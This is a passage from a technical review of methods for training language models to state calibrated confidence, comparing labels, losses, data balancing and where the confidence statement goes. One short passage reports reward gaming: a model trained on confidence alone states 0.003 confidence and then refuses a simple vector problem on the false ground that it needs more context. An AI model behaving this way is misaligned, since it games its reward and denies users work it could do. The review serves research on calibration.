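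The saving was less complete for Llama 3 8B, where the two-step method reached 0.795 on the familiar collections, against 0.833 for training with every success rate and 0.774 for 20-sample agreement without training. The researchers used the familiar test sets to choose which stage of training to keep, which slightly inflates those results. The other collections are a fairer test, but they too consist of short factual questions, mostly built from Wikipedia. On MMLU's multiple-choice questions, the two-step method did better than training on all the success rates without the consistency step.

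The method also takes a lot of computing time, because it samples twenty answers to each of 567,647 questions, or more than 11 million in total. In exchange, it does not need known answers.

### Turning agreement into accuracy

In *Uncertainty Distillation*, Hager, Mueller and colleagues (2025) use the mapped score, expressed in words. They sampled 100 answers to each of 20,000 questions from MMLU, and did the same with 20,000 from SocialIQA, a multiple-choice set about everyday social situations. The program merged answers that differed only in form and recorded how often each appeared.

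It then fitted an isotonic regression, a curve that never falls, to map an answer's frequency to the proportion of such answers that were correct. The program divided the results into five equal ranges, from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence", and added the matching phrase to the answer. The last step was ordinary supervised fine-tuning on these replies. The regression matters a good deal for some models. Llama 3.2 3B reached an AUROC of 0.784 on SocialIQA with it and 0.680 without it.

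These labels are answer-level, so if the samples contain both "Canberra" and "Sydney", each gets its own frequency and phrase. The map uses only the frequency, so a wrong answer that the model gives every time gets the same phrase as a right answer it gives every time. The known answers correct the average error at each frequency, but they don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones that share a frequency.

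Each pair in the table shows the untrained model first, which the researchers simply asked for a confidence phrase, and then the trained model. The last column gives the trained model's accuracy on answers it marked "high" or "very high".

| Questions | Model | AUROC | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy at high confidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.548 → 0.743 | 61.3 → 53.2 | 75.9 |
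| MMLU | Ministral 8B | 0.587 → 0.693 | 63.7 → 60.1 | 76.6 |
| SocialIQA | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.545 → 0.784 | 68.5 → 65.3 | 83.3 |
| SocialIQA | Ministral 8B | 0.539 → 0.632 | 72.1 → 71.2 | 80.0 |

All four trained models also had a higher AUROC than a method that draws 20 samples for every test question and groups them by meaning. Hager and colleagues report no notable loss of accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with Llama's eight-point drop on MMLU. They don't report ECE, because a phrase such as "high confidence" has no exact number to compare with accuracy. They took their test questions from the same two datasets as the training questions and left new kinds of task to future work.

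The known answers should also come from questions the model hasn't trained on. Hager and colleagues tested this with two versions of T5, an older Google model. In the version that hadn't seen the questions, stated confidence reached an AUROC of 0.751, compared with 0.667 for confidence computed from token probabilities. In the version that had trained on them, stated confidence reached 0.873, but token probabilities reached 0.892. It is hard to check whether a current model has seen the questions without access to its training text.

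Sampling takes most of the computing time. For SocialIQA, it took 350 hours on Nvidia A100 processors, while fine-tuning a model took three hours on two of them.

### The noise in ten samples

A success rate from a few samples is an estimate, and its error is easy to calculate. If the true rate is $\mu$ and the program draws $K$ independent samples, the number of correct ones follows a binomial distribution, and the standard error of the estimated rate is

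$$\sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{K}}$$

For a question the model answers correctly 90% of the time, the standard error of the rate measured from ten samples is $\sqrt{0.09/10}$, or about 0.095. The chance of exactly nine correct answers is $10 \times 0.9^9 \times 0.1$, or 38.7%, so about 61% of such questions get a label other than 90%. About 35% get 100%, 19% get 80%, and the remaining 7% get 70% or less.

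More samples reduce the error slowly. Forty samples halve it to 0.047, and 100 bring it down to 0.03. The error is largest when the true rate is 0.5, where even 100 samples leave a 95% margin of about ten points either way. Yang, Wu and colleagues chose 100 samples to measure success rates in their tests, because larger numbers improved the estimates too little to justify the extra sampling.

Training can tolerate far more noise in the scores than direct measurement can, because the errors are as likely to be too high as too low and cancel out across similar questions. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* tested this by cutting the samples behind each consistency score from 20 to two. When agreement among the samples was used directly as the measure of confidence, AUROC on the familiar collections fell from 0.736 to 0.680. For the model trained to predict that agreement, AUROC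 fell only from 0.712 to 0.707, and after further training on the 1,000 success rates it was 0.844 in both cases.

*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reduces the measurement to a single comparison between two answers per question. Each comparison gives only "agree" or "disagree", but on average it equals the true consistency, so a model can learn to estimate consistency from comparisons across many questions. With a fixed budget, it is probably better to sample many questions a few times each than to measure a few questions precisely.

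These results depend on fitting the estimates with a method that targets the average label, which both experiments did but ordinary supervised fine-tuning does not.

### Labels from random samples, answers from greedy decoding

Before that, there is a mismatch that extra samples can't fix. The program measures success on random samples, but many deployed models decode greedily.

Suppose a model is asked when the Australian parliament moved to Canberra, and it answers 1927, the right year, in 60% of samples and 1913 in the other 40%. The success rate is 60%, but greedy decoding always picks 1927, so it is always right. If the percentages were swapped, the label would be 40% and the greedy answer would always be wrong. A model that had learned every success rate perfectly would be underconfident in its greedy answer in the first case and overconfident in the second. When the wrong answers are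 scattered, the greedy answer can be right even with a success rate of 30%, because the correct answer may still be the most common one.

Yang, Wu and colleagues lowered the sampling temperature, which favours likelier tokens and so brings sampling closer to greedy decoding. They did not test greedy decoding itself. For OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on TriviaQA, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.25 raised average accuracy only from 65.1% to 65.7%. Success rates on individual questions changed much more, with a mean squared change of 0.021, which corresponds to a typical shift of about 14 percentage points.

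The mismatch does limited damage because the average is stable. A model can't recall the exact success rate of a question it has never seen, so it estimates from similar questions, and the shifts largely cancel across those questions. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* used success rates from random samples as training labels and tested on greedy answers, and ECE was still about 0.05. A developer can avoid the mismatch by grading the greedy answer and training on right-or-wrong labels.

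### What ordinary fine-tuning learns from the labels

Supervised fine-tuning uses the cross-entropy loss, which is smaller the more probability the model gives to the tokens in the training reply. Consider all the training examples that look the same to the model when it is about to write its confidence. Let $P(c)$ be the share of them with label $c$, and $q(c)$ the probability that the model writes $c$. The average loss is

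$$-\sum_c P(c)\log q(c) = H(P) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, q)$$

The first term is the entropy of the labels, a measure of how varied they are, and the model can't change it. The second measures how far the model's probabilities are from the label shares. It is never negative and is zero only when $q = P$. Training therefore pushes the model to reproduce the whole distribution of labels, a classical result that *TokenPB* (2026) proves. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) gives this property as the reason supervised fine-tuning favours well-calibrated token probabilities.

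A reply contains only one label, and greedy decoding picks the most probable one. Suppose the confidence comes before the answer and every training label is either "100%" or "0%". For questions that the model gets right 60% of the time, a perfectly trained model gives "100%" a probability of 0.6 and "0%" a probability of 0.4. Greedy decoding then always writes "100%". Random sampling writes "100%" six times in ten and "0%" the other four, which averages to the correct 60%. With either method, no single reply shows the reader the 60% that the model has learned.

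Success-rate labels reduce this problem because each one is already an average, but they don't remove it. Suppose 40% of a group of similar-looking questions have the label 100%, and the other 60% are spread evenly over 0%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%. The average label is 55%, but greedy decoding still outputs "100%".

Noise has a similar effect near the ends of the scale. With ten samples, 100% is the most likely label for any question with a true success rate above 10/11, or about 91%. A perfectly trained model with greedy decoding would state 100% confidence on all such questions. Cacioli found an extreme version of this effect in Gemma 3 4B, which learned to state almost all-or-nothing confidence from ten-sample consistency scores.

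Cross-entropy also ignores the order of numbers. If the label is 90, it treats 80 and 10 as equally wrong, a weakness that *REAL* (2026) points out in models that grade other models' work. The model may still learn that 80 and 90 are similar, because they follow similar questions in training.

One fix is to change how the program reads the number, without changing training. *TRACT* (2025) explains that picking the most likely number minimizes the chance of missing the exact label, while averaging all the possible numbers, weighted by their probabilities, minimizes the squared error. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) tried this averaging on the digits of Qwen3-32B's stated confidence. AUROC rose by only 0.9 percentage points, but the scores became much finer, and the share of answers covered by the five most common values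 fell from 92% to 1%. To reach 98% accuracy on the answers they kept, a user had to reject 28.1% of answers instead of 39.7%. The averaging requires access to token probabilities, and the program must replace the number the model wrote with the average.

Other fixes change the loss. *TRACT* and *REAL* both build on a loss that squares the gap between the averaged number and the label. *HouseholdBench* (2026), which tests how well models predict household finances, adds a loss that grows with the distance between the numbers the model might write and the right one. Models trained with this loss predicted numbers and probabilities better than models given ordinary fine-tuning, and it added about 1% to the compute. But a plain distance is smallest at the median, which is still 100% for the 60–40 labels above, while a squared distance is smallest at the average.

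### ConfTuner's loss

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, designed a loss that makes right-or-wrong labels work with greedy decoding. The model answers a question and then states its confidence on a scale from 0 to $N$, with one token for each value. The program grades the answer as $y = 1$ or $y = 0$. It reads the probability $q_i$ that the model gives to each confidence token, where token $i$ stands for the confidence $p_i = i/N$, and computes

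$$\text{loss} = \sum_i q_i\,(p_i - y)^2$$

This is the Brier score the model would get on average if it drew its confidence at random from those probabilities. Now let $\eta$ be the true probability that the answer is correct. The expected cost of always writing the value $p_i$ is

$$\eta(1-p_i)^2 + (1-\eta)p_i^2 = (p_i - \eta)^2 + \eta(1-\eta)$$

This is smallest for the value nearest to $\eta$. The total loss is the average of these per-value losses weighted by $q_i$, so it is lowest when all the probability is on the token with the smallest loss. Greedy decoding and random sampling then give the same number.

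For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the expected costs are:

| What the model writes | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Always 0% | 0.60 |
| Always 50% | 0.25 |
| Always 60% | 0.24 |
| Always 70% | 0.25 |
| Always 100% | 0.40 |
| 100% six times in ten, otherwise 0% | 0.48 |

Training with cross-entropy on the same labels produces exactly the last row, which has twice the loss of "60%" here. A loss that averages the numbers before squaring would score that row the same as "60%", because its average is 60%. Squaring each value before averaging adds a penalty for spreading the probability. The final push toward the right number is weak, since an error of ten points adds only 0.01 to the loss.

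The proof shows where the minimum lies, but real training may stop well short of it. Li, Wu and colleagues trained three models on 2,000 HotpotQA questions, which combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, with one answer per question. They tested the models on new HotpotQA questions and on four datasets not used in training: GSM8K, TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions need unstated reasoning steps. Each cell shows the figure before and after training.

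| Model | ECE, HotpotQA | ECE, average of the other four | AUROC, HotpotQA | AUROC, average of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.480 → 0.041 | 0.226 → 0.125 | 0.688 → 0.738 | 0.568 → 0.658 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.631 → 0.421 | 0.315 → 0.254 | 0.686 → 0.718 | 0.598 → 0.678 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.677 → 0.103 | 0.380 → 0.210 | 0.520 → 0.791 | 0.522 → 0.654 |

The Llama result on HotpotQA is excellent, but Qwen, trained with the same loss, was still off by 42 points on average on the kind of question it had trained on. Results on unseen datasets also varied. Llama's ECE was 0.039 on TriviaQA but 0.196 on TruthfulQA, and Ministral's AUROC on StrategyQA was 0.515, about chance. The training questions clearly matter as well as the loss. When the researchers trained Llama on GSM8K instead of HotpotQA, its ECE improved from 0.128 to 0.075 on GSM8K but rose from 0.041 to 0.231 on HotpotQA.

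Llama also needed some ordinary fine-tuning loss mixed in, because without it the model sometimes left out its confidence or repeated itself. Its accuracy fell from 36.2% to 33.2% on HotpotQA and from 71.1% to 66.8% on StrategyQA.

The method can also train one model to state confidence in another model's answers. A Llama model trained this way on answers from GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, had an average ECE of 0.097 over the five datasets, compared with 0.164 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence. AUROC was also better, at 0.628 compared with 0.595. This is possible because a right-or-wrong label depends only on the answer, so it can be used whichever model wrote the answer.

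Training ConfTuner took four minutes on four processors. SaySelf, which Xu and colleagues published in 2024, labeled each question with a confidence estimated from repeated samples and taught the model to write out reasons for its doubts. Li, Wu and colleagues count 100 samples for each of 90,000 questions in SaySelf's training data, or nine million in all, compared with 2,000 for ConfTuner. When SaySelf was retrained on the same Llama model as ConfTuner, its average ECE over the five datasets was 0.249, compared with 0.108 for ConfTuner.

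SaySelf differs from ConfTuner in both its labels and its loss, so we can't tell from the comparison which one accounts for the gain. Li, Wu and colleagues also didn't test plain success-rate labels with ordinary fine-tuning, which Jang and colleagues used to get an ECE below 0.06 on GSM8K. A fair comparison would use the same model, pool of questions and total number of sampled answers for both methods. ConfTuner could then train on ten times as many questions as a method that needs ten samples for each.

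## Which questions and answers must the training data include?

A model learns very little from even a well-chosen label if almost every training example has the same one. Cacioli encountered this problem in April 2026 while trying to correct the stated confidence of Gemma 3 4B. Before training, the model stated maximum confidence in 97.7% of its replies. Cacioli had published the experiment's plan and criteria for success before collecting any results.

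### A training set with almost no doubt in it

The program drew ten answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions and counted the correct ones. This count measures the success rate because it depends on the answer key, although Cacioli calls it self-consistency. The program turned the count into a label, from 5% for no correct answers, 15% for one and 25% for two, up to 90% for nine and 95% for ten. Each training reply gave the model's most frequent answer, followed by the label.

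To avoid teaching the model false answers, the plan also included a filter that kept a question only if the most frequent answer was correct. Of the 2,000 questions, 1,107 passed. The filter did far more damage than it might have, because Gemma 3 4B nearly always got a question right every time or wrong every time, so nearly all the remaining questions were ones it always got right.

| Correct samples | Label | Questions before the filter | Questions after the filter |
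|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 95% | 963 | 963 |
| 1 to 9 of 10 | 15% to 90% | 308 | 144 |
| 0 of 10 | 5% | 729 | 0 |

The filter removed every 5% label and left 87% of the examples with a 95% label. On 1,000 new questions, the trained model stated the maximum confidence in 98.4% of its replies. Its AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and its accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%. The preregistered rules required stopping the project after this result.

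The failure occurred because greedy decoding writes the label that was most common among similar training questions. The model could write a confidence below 95% only where another label outnumbered "95%" among similar questions. There were hardly any such groups, because the 144 exceptions were scattered over several labels. A model that ignores the question and gives "95%" a probability of 0.87 already fits these labels well, so training does little to teach it which questions are hard.

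### The follow-up with all 2,000 questions

Cacioli then repeated the training without the filter, a step that was not in the original plan. This run included the 893 questions whose most frequent answer was wrong, each with that answer and its label. Now 729 examples had the label 5% and 963 had 95%. Always writing "95%" would miss more than half of the labels, so the model had to learn what distinguished the two groups.

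AUROC on the new questions rose by 0.220 to 0.774, which is better than the 0.701 from first-token probabilities. Cacioli's paired estimate of the improvement is smaller, at 0.168 (95% interval 0.132 to 0.203), and Cacioli doesn't explain the discrepancy.

A control run used the same answers and equally varied labels, but shuffled the labels among the questions. Its AUROC was 0.501, which is about chance. Both runs ended with about the same training loss, so the model seems to have memorised the shuffled labels about as well as the real ones, but it learned something it could use on new questions only from the real ones. Varied labels are necessary but not enough, because the low labels also have to be on the right questions.

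The trained model almost always stated a confidence of 5% or 95%. Of the 494 answers given 5%, 22.3% were correct, and of the 498 given 95%, 77.1% were correct. Cacioli doesn't report ECE, but it works out to about 0.175 from these figures, because the 5% answers were correct 17 points more often than stated and the 95% answers 18 points less often. A user who read "5%" as 22% and "95%" as 77% would have well-calibrated confidence on questions like these, though with only two levels.

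Those two levels did little more than separate questions the model usually gets right from ones it usually gets wrong. Cacioli had also planned to check whether confidence improved among questions of similar difficulty. On medium questions, which the model got right in four to seven of ten samples, AUROC fell by 0.233. On hard ones it rose by 0.176, but the interval ran from −0.214 to 0.374.

Cacioli calls the follow-up exploratory and in need of replication, because it used one model and one random seed (the number that sets the randomness in a training run) and was designed after the first attempt failed. Accuracy also fell by 7.5 points, to 49.7%, so the model changed its answers as well as its confidence. Some of the gain in AUROC could come from answers that are easier to classify, although the control makes it unlikely that this explains the whole gain.

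### A result blurred by answer formats

Cacioli also tested the unfiltered model on 498 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which was not in the training data. AUROC rose modestly, from 0.535 to 0.616. Accuracy rose from 54.2% to 77.4%, which would be a surprisingly large gain if it came from training on 2,000 trivia questions.

The three versions of the model formatted their answers differently, and Cacioli used a different program to read each format. The untrained model wrote "Answer: C", and all 498 of its replies were readable. The trained model wrote a lower-case letter followed by the option's text, and 470 of its replies were readable. The model trained on shuffled labels mostly wrote long explanations, and the program could find an answer in only 66 of its replies.

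The control's accuracy of 56.1% comes from 37 correct answers out of 66 readable replies. Chance alone could move that figure by about 12 points either way, and the readable replies may not be typical. The trained model would still score 73% if its 28 unreadable replies counted as wrong. But Cacioli suggests that the concise format may have helped the model choose the right option. The MMLU result is weak evidence that the confidence transferred, and weaker evidence that confidence training makes a model more accurate.

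### The case for and against wrong answers

Cacioli's filter addressed a reasonable worry about wrong answers in the training set. Including them can teach the model to reproduce them, but without them the model has no examples of when low confidence is appropriate. Hager and colleagues measured this trade-off by varying the number of wrong answers they allowed for each question. They used two versions of the older T5 model, one of which had already been trained on the questions.

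| Wrong answers allowed | AUROC, questions unseen | Accuracy, questions unseen | AUROC, questions seen | Accuracy, questions seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.723 | 52.9% | 0.868 | 60.9% |
| 1 | 0.737 | 48.6% | 0.876 | 62.0% |
| 2 | 0.751 | 44.9% | 0.873 | 61.4% |
| 3 | 0.757 | 44.7% | 0.883 | 61.1% |

Adding three wrong answers per question raised AUROC by 0.034 but lowered accuracy by eight points for the model that hadn't seen the questions. The other model's accuracy barely changed. Hager and colleagues recommend adding few wrong answers and allowed at most one per question in their main experiments.

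The way the training set was built probably explains part of the loss. If the model answers "Canberra" in 90 of 100 samples and "Sydney" in the other ten, the program can write one training example for each answer. "Sydney" then makes up half of the training answers to that question, compared with a tenth of the model's own answers, so training makes the mistake more likely.

Including only the most frequent answer to each question carries less of this risk, because greedy decoding would usually produce that answer anyway. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) kept only the most frequent answer, whether or not it was correct, and selected questions to spread the consistency scores more evenly. Averaged over three kinds of question, the AUROC of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini rose by 0.17. Its accuracy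 changed by one point, with an interval from about zero to three.

Cacioli's own results also suggest that wrong answers did not cause the drop in accuracy. The model scored 49.6% after training on only correct answers and 49.7% after training on a set with 45% wrong answers. A more likely cause is something the two runs shared, such as the training settings or the short replies.

Leaving out wrong answers doesn't always ruin the confidence either. In the T5 experiment, AUROC was already 0.723 without any. Wang and colleagues compared training with and without wrong answers on Qwen3-8B. They set each label halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the outcome of the particular answer, so a correct answer gets a label just above 50% if the model almost never solves the question, and 100% if it always does.

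| Training, averaged over eight mathematics tests | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 0.344 | 0.719 |
| Confidence on correct replies only | 59.9% | 0.170 | 0.776 |
| Confidence on all replies | 58.5% | 0.142 | 0.799 |

Training on correct replies alone produced most of the improvement, even though their labels could not fall below 51%. Unlike Cacioli's filtered set, this set included many correct answers to hard questions, so the labels still varied with difficulty. Adding wrong replies produced a smaller gain. Wang and colleagues applied the loss only to the confidence stated in those replies, so the model was not trained to write the wrong solutions. Jang and colleagues also trained only the confidence.

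The choice of questions therefore seems to matter more than whether the training data includes wrong answers. A program can leave out wrong answers with only modest harm to the results, as long as it keeps the questions that are hard for the model.

### Low confidence without wrong answers

The "I'm about 90% confident" recipe from *Alignment for Honesty* also uses no wrong answers, but it keeps the hard questions and pairs each with either a refusal or a correct answer that states a low confidence percentage.

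Applying the recipe to Cacioli's 2,000 questions would turn the 729 that the model always missed into refusals. It would also keep all 308 questions with mixed results, while the filter kept 144. But 963 (76%) of the 1,271 replies that give a percentage would still state 100%. A model trained on this set could learn when to refuse and still state very high confidence whenever it answered.

The original training set probably had a better spread. The researchers chose equal numbers of questions that Llama 2 Chat answered correctly and incorrectly under greedy decoding. They estimate that the model could hardly have known the answers to about a quarter of the questions. That leaves roughly another quarter that it missed under greedy decoding but probably answered correctly in at least one of ten samples. Most of these would have received low percentages.

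A sharp cutoff between answering and refusing can give near-identical questions opposite labels. If a model answers a question correctly 10% of the time, there is a 35% chance that ten samples will contain no correct answer. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) identifies these conflicting labels as one reason that models trained to refuse also refuse questions they can answer. The other reason is that a model can learn an answer during this training while the question is still labeled for refusal.

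### How balancing changes the base rate

*Alignment for Honesty* used equal numbers of questions the model got right and wrong, to keep it from refusing too often or too rarely. This split also changes the base rate, the share of questions the model gets right. Llama 2 Chat answered 73.7% of the TriviaQA test questions correctly, but only half of those in the balanced set.

The effect is easiest to calculate for right-or-wrong labels. Let $r$ be the share of correct answers among ordinary questions and $r'$ the share in the training set. Suppose that answers of a certain kind are normally right with probability $p$. If the program selects examples only by whether the answer was right, the share of correct answers of that kind in the training set, $p'$, satisfies

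$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{r'/(1-r')}{r/(1-r)}$$

With $r = 0.737$ and $r' = 0.5$, the last fraction is about 0.36. Answers that are normally right 90% of the time are right only 76% of the time in the balanced set, and answers that are normally right 60% of the time are right only 35% of the time. So a model that learned the balanced set perfectly would be underconfident on ordinary questions.

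Success-rate labels reduce this effect, because balancing doesn't change any question's label. But the model has to estimate a new question's success rate from similar training questions, and a balanced set contains more hard questions. Balancing therefore lowers the model's stated confidence unless it recognises difficulty perfectly. A model that couldn't recognise difficulty at all would state about 50% where 74% was right.

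Wang and colleagues balanced their data more thoroughly, drawing 349 examples for each of 100 label values. Before balancing, 61% of the labels were exactly 0% or 100%, and a model trained on that set stated one of those two values 76% of the time. Balancing cut that share to 14%. It also lowered ECE from 0.164 to 0.142, but AUROC fell slightly, from 0.817 to 0.799, so a wider range of stated percentages doesn't necessarily mean better discrimination. Wang and colleagues wanted the range mainly to prepare the model for reinforcement learning.

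The balanced model was much better calibrated on hard tests and much worse on an easy one. On AIME 2025, a set of competition problems, it solved about a third and ECE fell from 0.528 to 0.066. On GSM8K, it got 94.6% right and ECE rose from 0.034 to 0.306, which at that accuracy can only mean underconfidence. A model would behave this way if it had learned the base rate of correct answers in a harder training set. Balancing can't be the whole cause, though, because the untrained model got only 61% of questions from the training collection right even before balancing. Wang and colleagues give no GSM8K result for unbalanced data, which would separate the effect of balancing from that of the collection's difficulty.

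The best share of refusals in the training data has to be found by experiment. *FinRAG-12B* (2026), which describes a model that answers banking questions from retrieved documents, varied the share of training examples without a supported answer from 10% to 30%. A share of 22% gave the best balance, and above 26% the model refused too many questions it could have answered. These refusals depend on whether the documents contain the answer, so the 22% is no guide for a model that answers from memory.

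A training set with the right share of refusals can still be inadequate if all the refusals involve obscure facts. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* found that refusals learned on such facts carry over poorly to mistakes like "Sydney". The training set therefore needs both questions that the model consistently gets wrong and questions on which it guesses.

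## Does it matter whether confidence comes before or after the answer, and in numbers or words?

A confidence sentence at the start of a reply can depend only on the question, so it gives question-level confidence. A confidence sentence after the answer can also depend on the answer and any working, so it can give answer-level confidence.

Suppose a model solves a certain problem 8 times in 10. Before it starts, the right confidence is 80% on every attempt. Afterwards, the working may give evidence of whether that attempt succeeded. Suppose the working is consistent in 80 of 100 attempts, and 76 of those answers are right, while only 4 of the other 20 are right. A well-calibrated model would then state 95% when the working is consistent and 20% when it isn't. Its average confidence is still 80%, but the Brier score for this problem falls from 0.16 to 0.07, and AUROC rises from 0.5 to 0.875.

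A confidence statement at the start of a response can still describe a particular answer if the model has already settled on one. For a short fact such as Australia's capital, the model may have worked out "Canberra" before it writes anything. Many current models also reason in text the user doesn't see, so the first visible sentence may come after the model has found its answer.

### Confidence in both places

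Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, trained models to state confidence twice, before reasoning and after answering. They used reinforcement learning, with 32 attempts at each problem. A program compared the first estimate with the success rate $\hat{p}$ over all 32 attempts, and the second with the outcome $c$ of that attempt, 1 if correct and 0 if wrong:

$$R_{\text{before}} = 1 - (p_{\text{before}} - \hat{p})^2 \qquad R_{\text{after}} = 1 - (p_{\text{after}} - c)^2$$

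Correct answers earned a separate reward, because otherwise a model could score well by answering wrongly and stating low confidence.

Two replies from the 7B model show how its first and final estimates can differ. Asked whose secretary Della Street was, it began at 20%, produced the answer Perry Mason while reasoning, and ended at 90%. On a problem about the spread of flu, it began at 80%, found that no whole number fitted its equation, guessed 14, which is wrong, and ended at 30%.

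Finlay and colleagues also trained comparison models with only one estimate, using the same 30,000 mathematics problems. Each cell below gives ECE and then AUROC for the 30B model, based on the final estimate where there are two. BigMathDigits contains new problems like those in training, GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, and SimpleQA contains questions about obscure facts. The model answered only about 5% of the SimpleQA questions correctly.

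| Position and target | BigMathDigits | GPQA | TriviaQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before, success rate | 0.023 / 0.508 | 0.190 / 0.571 | 0.183 / 0.495 | 0.756 / 0.487 |
| After, right or wrong | 0.029 / 0.807 | 0.130 / 0.618 | 0.144 / 0.808 | 0.437 / 0.670 |
| After, success rate | 0.039 / 0.787 | 0.090 / 0.733 | 0.183 / 0.868 | 0.492 / 0.683 |
| After, average of both targets | 0.027 / 0.811 | 0.100 / 0.697 | 0.119 / 0.839 | 0.374 / 0.599 |
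| Both positions, matching targets | 0.022 / 0.797 | 0.025 / 0.731 | 0.111 / 0.857 | 0.399 / 0.673 |
| Both positions, targets swapped | 0.087 / 0.739 | 0.143 / 0.725 | 0.256 / 0.840 | 0.536 / 0.698 |

With matching targets, the 30B model had the lowest ECE on three of the four sets. The 7B model beat every single-estimate version on all four. Its ECE was 0.093 on GPQA, 0.082 on TriviaQA and 0.296 on SimpleQA, compared with 0.127, 0.121 and 0.464 for the best single-estimate version on each set.

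Discrimination improved much less. On TriviaQA, both model sizes reached their highest AUROC when trained on the success rate to give a single estimate after the answer. Jang and colleagues used the same combination with supervised fine-tuning. A question-level target can still produce a good AUROC, because a test set mixes easy and hard questions and the model only has to tell them apart.

Swapping the targets raised ECE on all three unfamiliar sets for both model sizes. On BigMathDigits, the swap slightly lowered the 7B model's ECE, from 0.028 to 0.024. The 30B comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the swap, because the swapped run spent 400 of its 500 training steps on a preliminary stage, while the matching 30B run spent only 100.

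Finlay and colleagues suggest that judging a question first helps the model judge its answer later, but this is hard to believe of the 30B model, because its opening estimates hardly differed between right and wrong answers. On SimpleQA they averaged 88% before both. On TriviaQA they averaged 89.9% before right answers and 88.5% before wrong ones, while the closing estimates averaged 79.7% and 52.5%. The 7B model's opening estimates were more useful, averaging 64% before right TriviaQA answers and 51% before wrong ones.

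### Costs and benefits of an early estimate

In *Confidence Before Answering*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), a different team from ConfTuner's, had more success with confidence stated first. Their method, CoCA, also uses the success rate as its target. It applies the confidence reward only to the confidence tokens and the correctness reward only to the answer tokens. Training Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics alone reduced its ECE from 0.54 to 0.09 on mathematics and from 0.66 to 0.14 on factual questions, but only from 0.30 to 0.28 on programming.

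The first row of the CALIBER table comes from a simplified CoCA that doesn't separate the rewards. Without separation, the confidence stated before the answer gets a weak training signal, because its target is the same in every attempt while the other rewards vary much more. The row's AUROC of about 0.5 therefore probably reflects the training more than the position of the confidence statement.

CoCA's authors also compared the two positions on Qwen2.5-7B, along with agreement among sampled answers.

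| Source of confidence | AUROC, mathematics | AUROC, programming | AUROC, factual questions | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among samples | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 1,685 to 9,549 |
| Statement after the answer | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 122 to 840 |
| Statement before the answer (CoCA) | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.70 | about 10 |

Stating confidence after the answer helped on mathematics, where the working can expose a mistake. It didn't help on factual questions, perhaps because a bare name or date adds little evidence. The result for programming is harder to explain, since code also contains visible mistakes. The methods also apply their rewards differently, so the position of the confidence statement isn't the only difference between them.

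CoCA's early estimate also lets a service choose between a cheap model and an expensive one before paying for an answer.

But a model that states its confidence first can make a low estimate accurate by then giving a useless reply. In one trial, Li and colleagues trained a model first for correct answers and then for confidence alone. It learned to state a low confidence, such as 0.003, and then decline to solve a simple vector problem on the grounds that it needed more context.

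Supervised fine-tuning can also make the answer depend on the words before it. *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 to write phrases of uncertainty. The model's accuracy was 63% when the phrase came before the answer and 80% when no phrase did.

### Turning probabilities into phrases

In *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Gorur (2024) tested three positions for the confidence statement, using supervised fine-tuning on Google's Gemini 1.0 models, which are now long out of date.

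The model answered each question four times and then judged each answer true or false. Its confidence was the probability it gave to "true" divided by the total probability it gave to "true" and "false". An isotonic regression fitted to questions with known answers corrected this figure, and a table based on a survey of readers converted it to a phrase. The table has eight ranges, from "impossible" for 0–1% to "certain" for 100%. The program put the phrase before or after the answer, or had a language model work it into the sentence.

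Confidence phrases placed after the answer had the lowest calibration error on TriviaQA and on AmbigQA, another set of factual questions. Chaudhry and colleagues think this is because a phrase at the end can't change the answer. The labels may also have contributed, since each was a rating of a particular answer, and when the phrase comes first, the model has to choose it before writing the answer.

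The method depends on the model's ability to judge its own answers. On TruthfulQA, which tests popular misconceptions, those judgments were poorly calibrated even after correction, so the researchers left that dataset out of training.

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, found that phrases expressing uncertainty did better within the sentence than at the end. They chose each phrase according to how many of the model's other samples were consistent with the answer. Their score measures how well the phrases match that consistency, from 0.5 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match. OLMo 2 13B rose from 0.52 to 0.78 with phrases inside the sentence, and to 0.73 with phrases at the end. The score doesn't measure whether answers are correct, so this finding doesn't contradict the Gemini result about calibration.

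Some of these replies open with the confidence phrase, as in "It is very likely that Woody Allen was the director". The phrase can still express confidence in the specific answer, because it affects which answer the model gives next. Suppose a model names Canberra in 80% of its samples and Sydney in 20%. Under this rule, four in five training replies call Canberra "quite likely", and one in five calls Sydney "almost impossible". A model that learns these proportions generates a phrase first and then an answer that fits it, so it still names Sydney one time in five but calls it "almost impossible".

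### How readers understand the phrases

Both teams took their phrases from research on how people read them, yet their tables disagree.

| Phrase | Chaudhry and colleagues | Eikema and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 100% | above 90% |
| Likely | 75–86% | 55–70% |
| Unlikely | 18–39% | 20–30% |
| Impossible | 0–1% | up to 10% |

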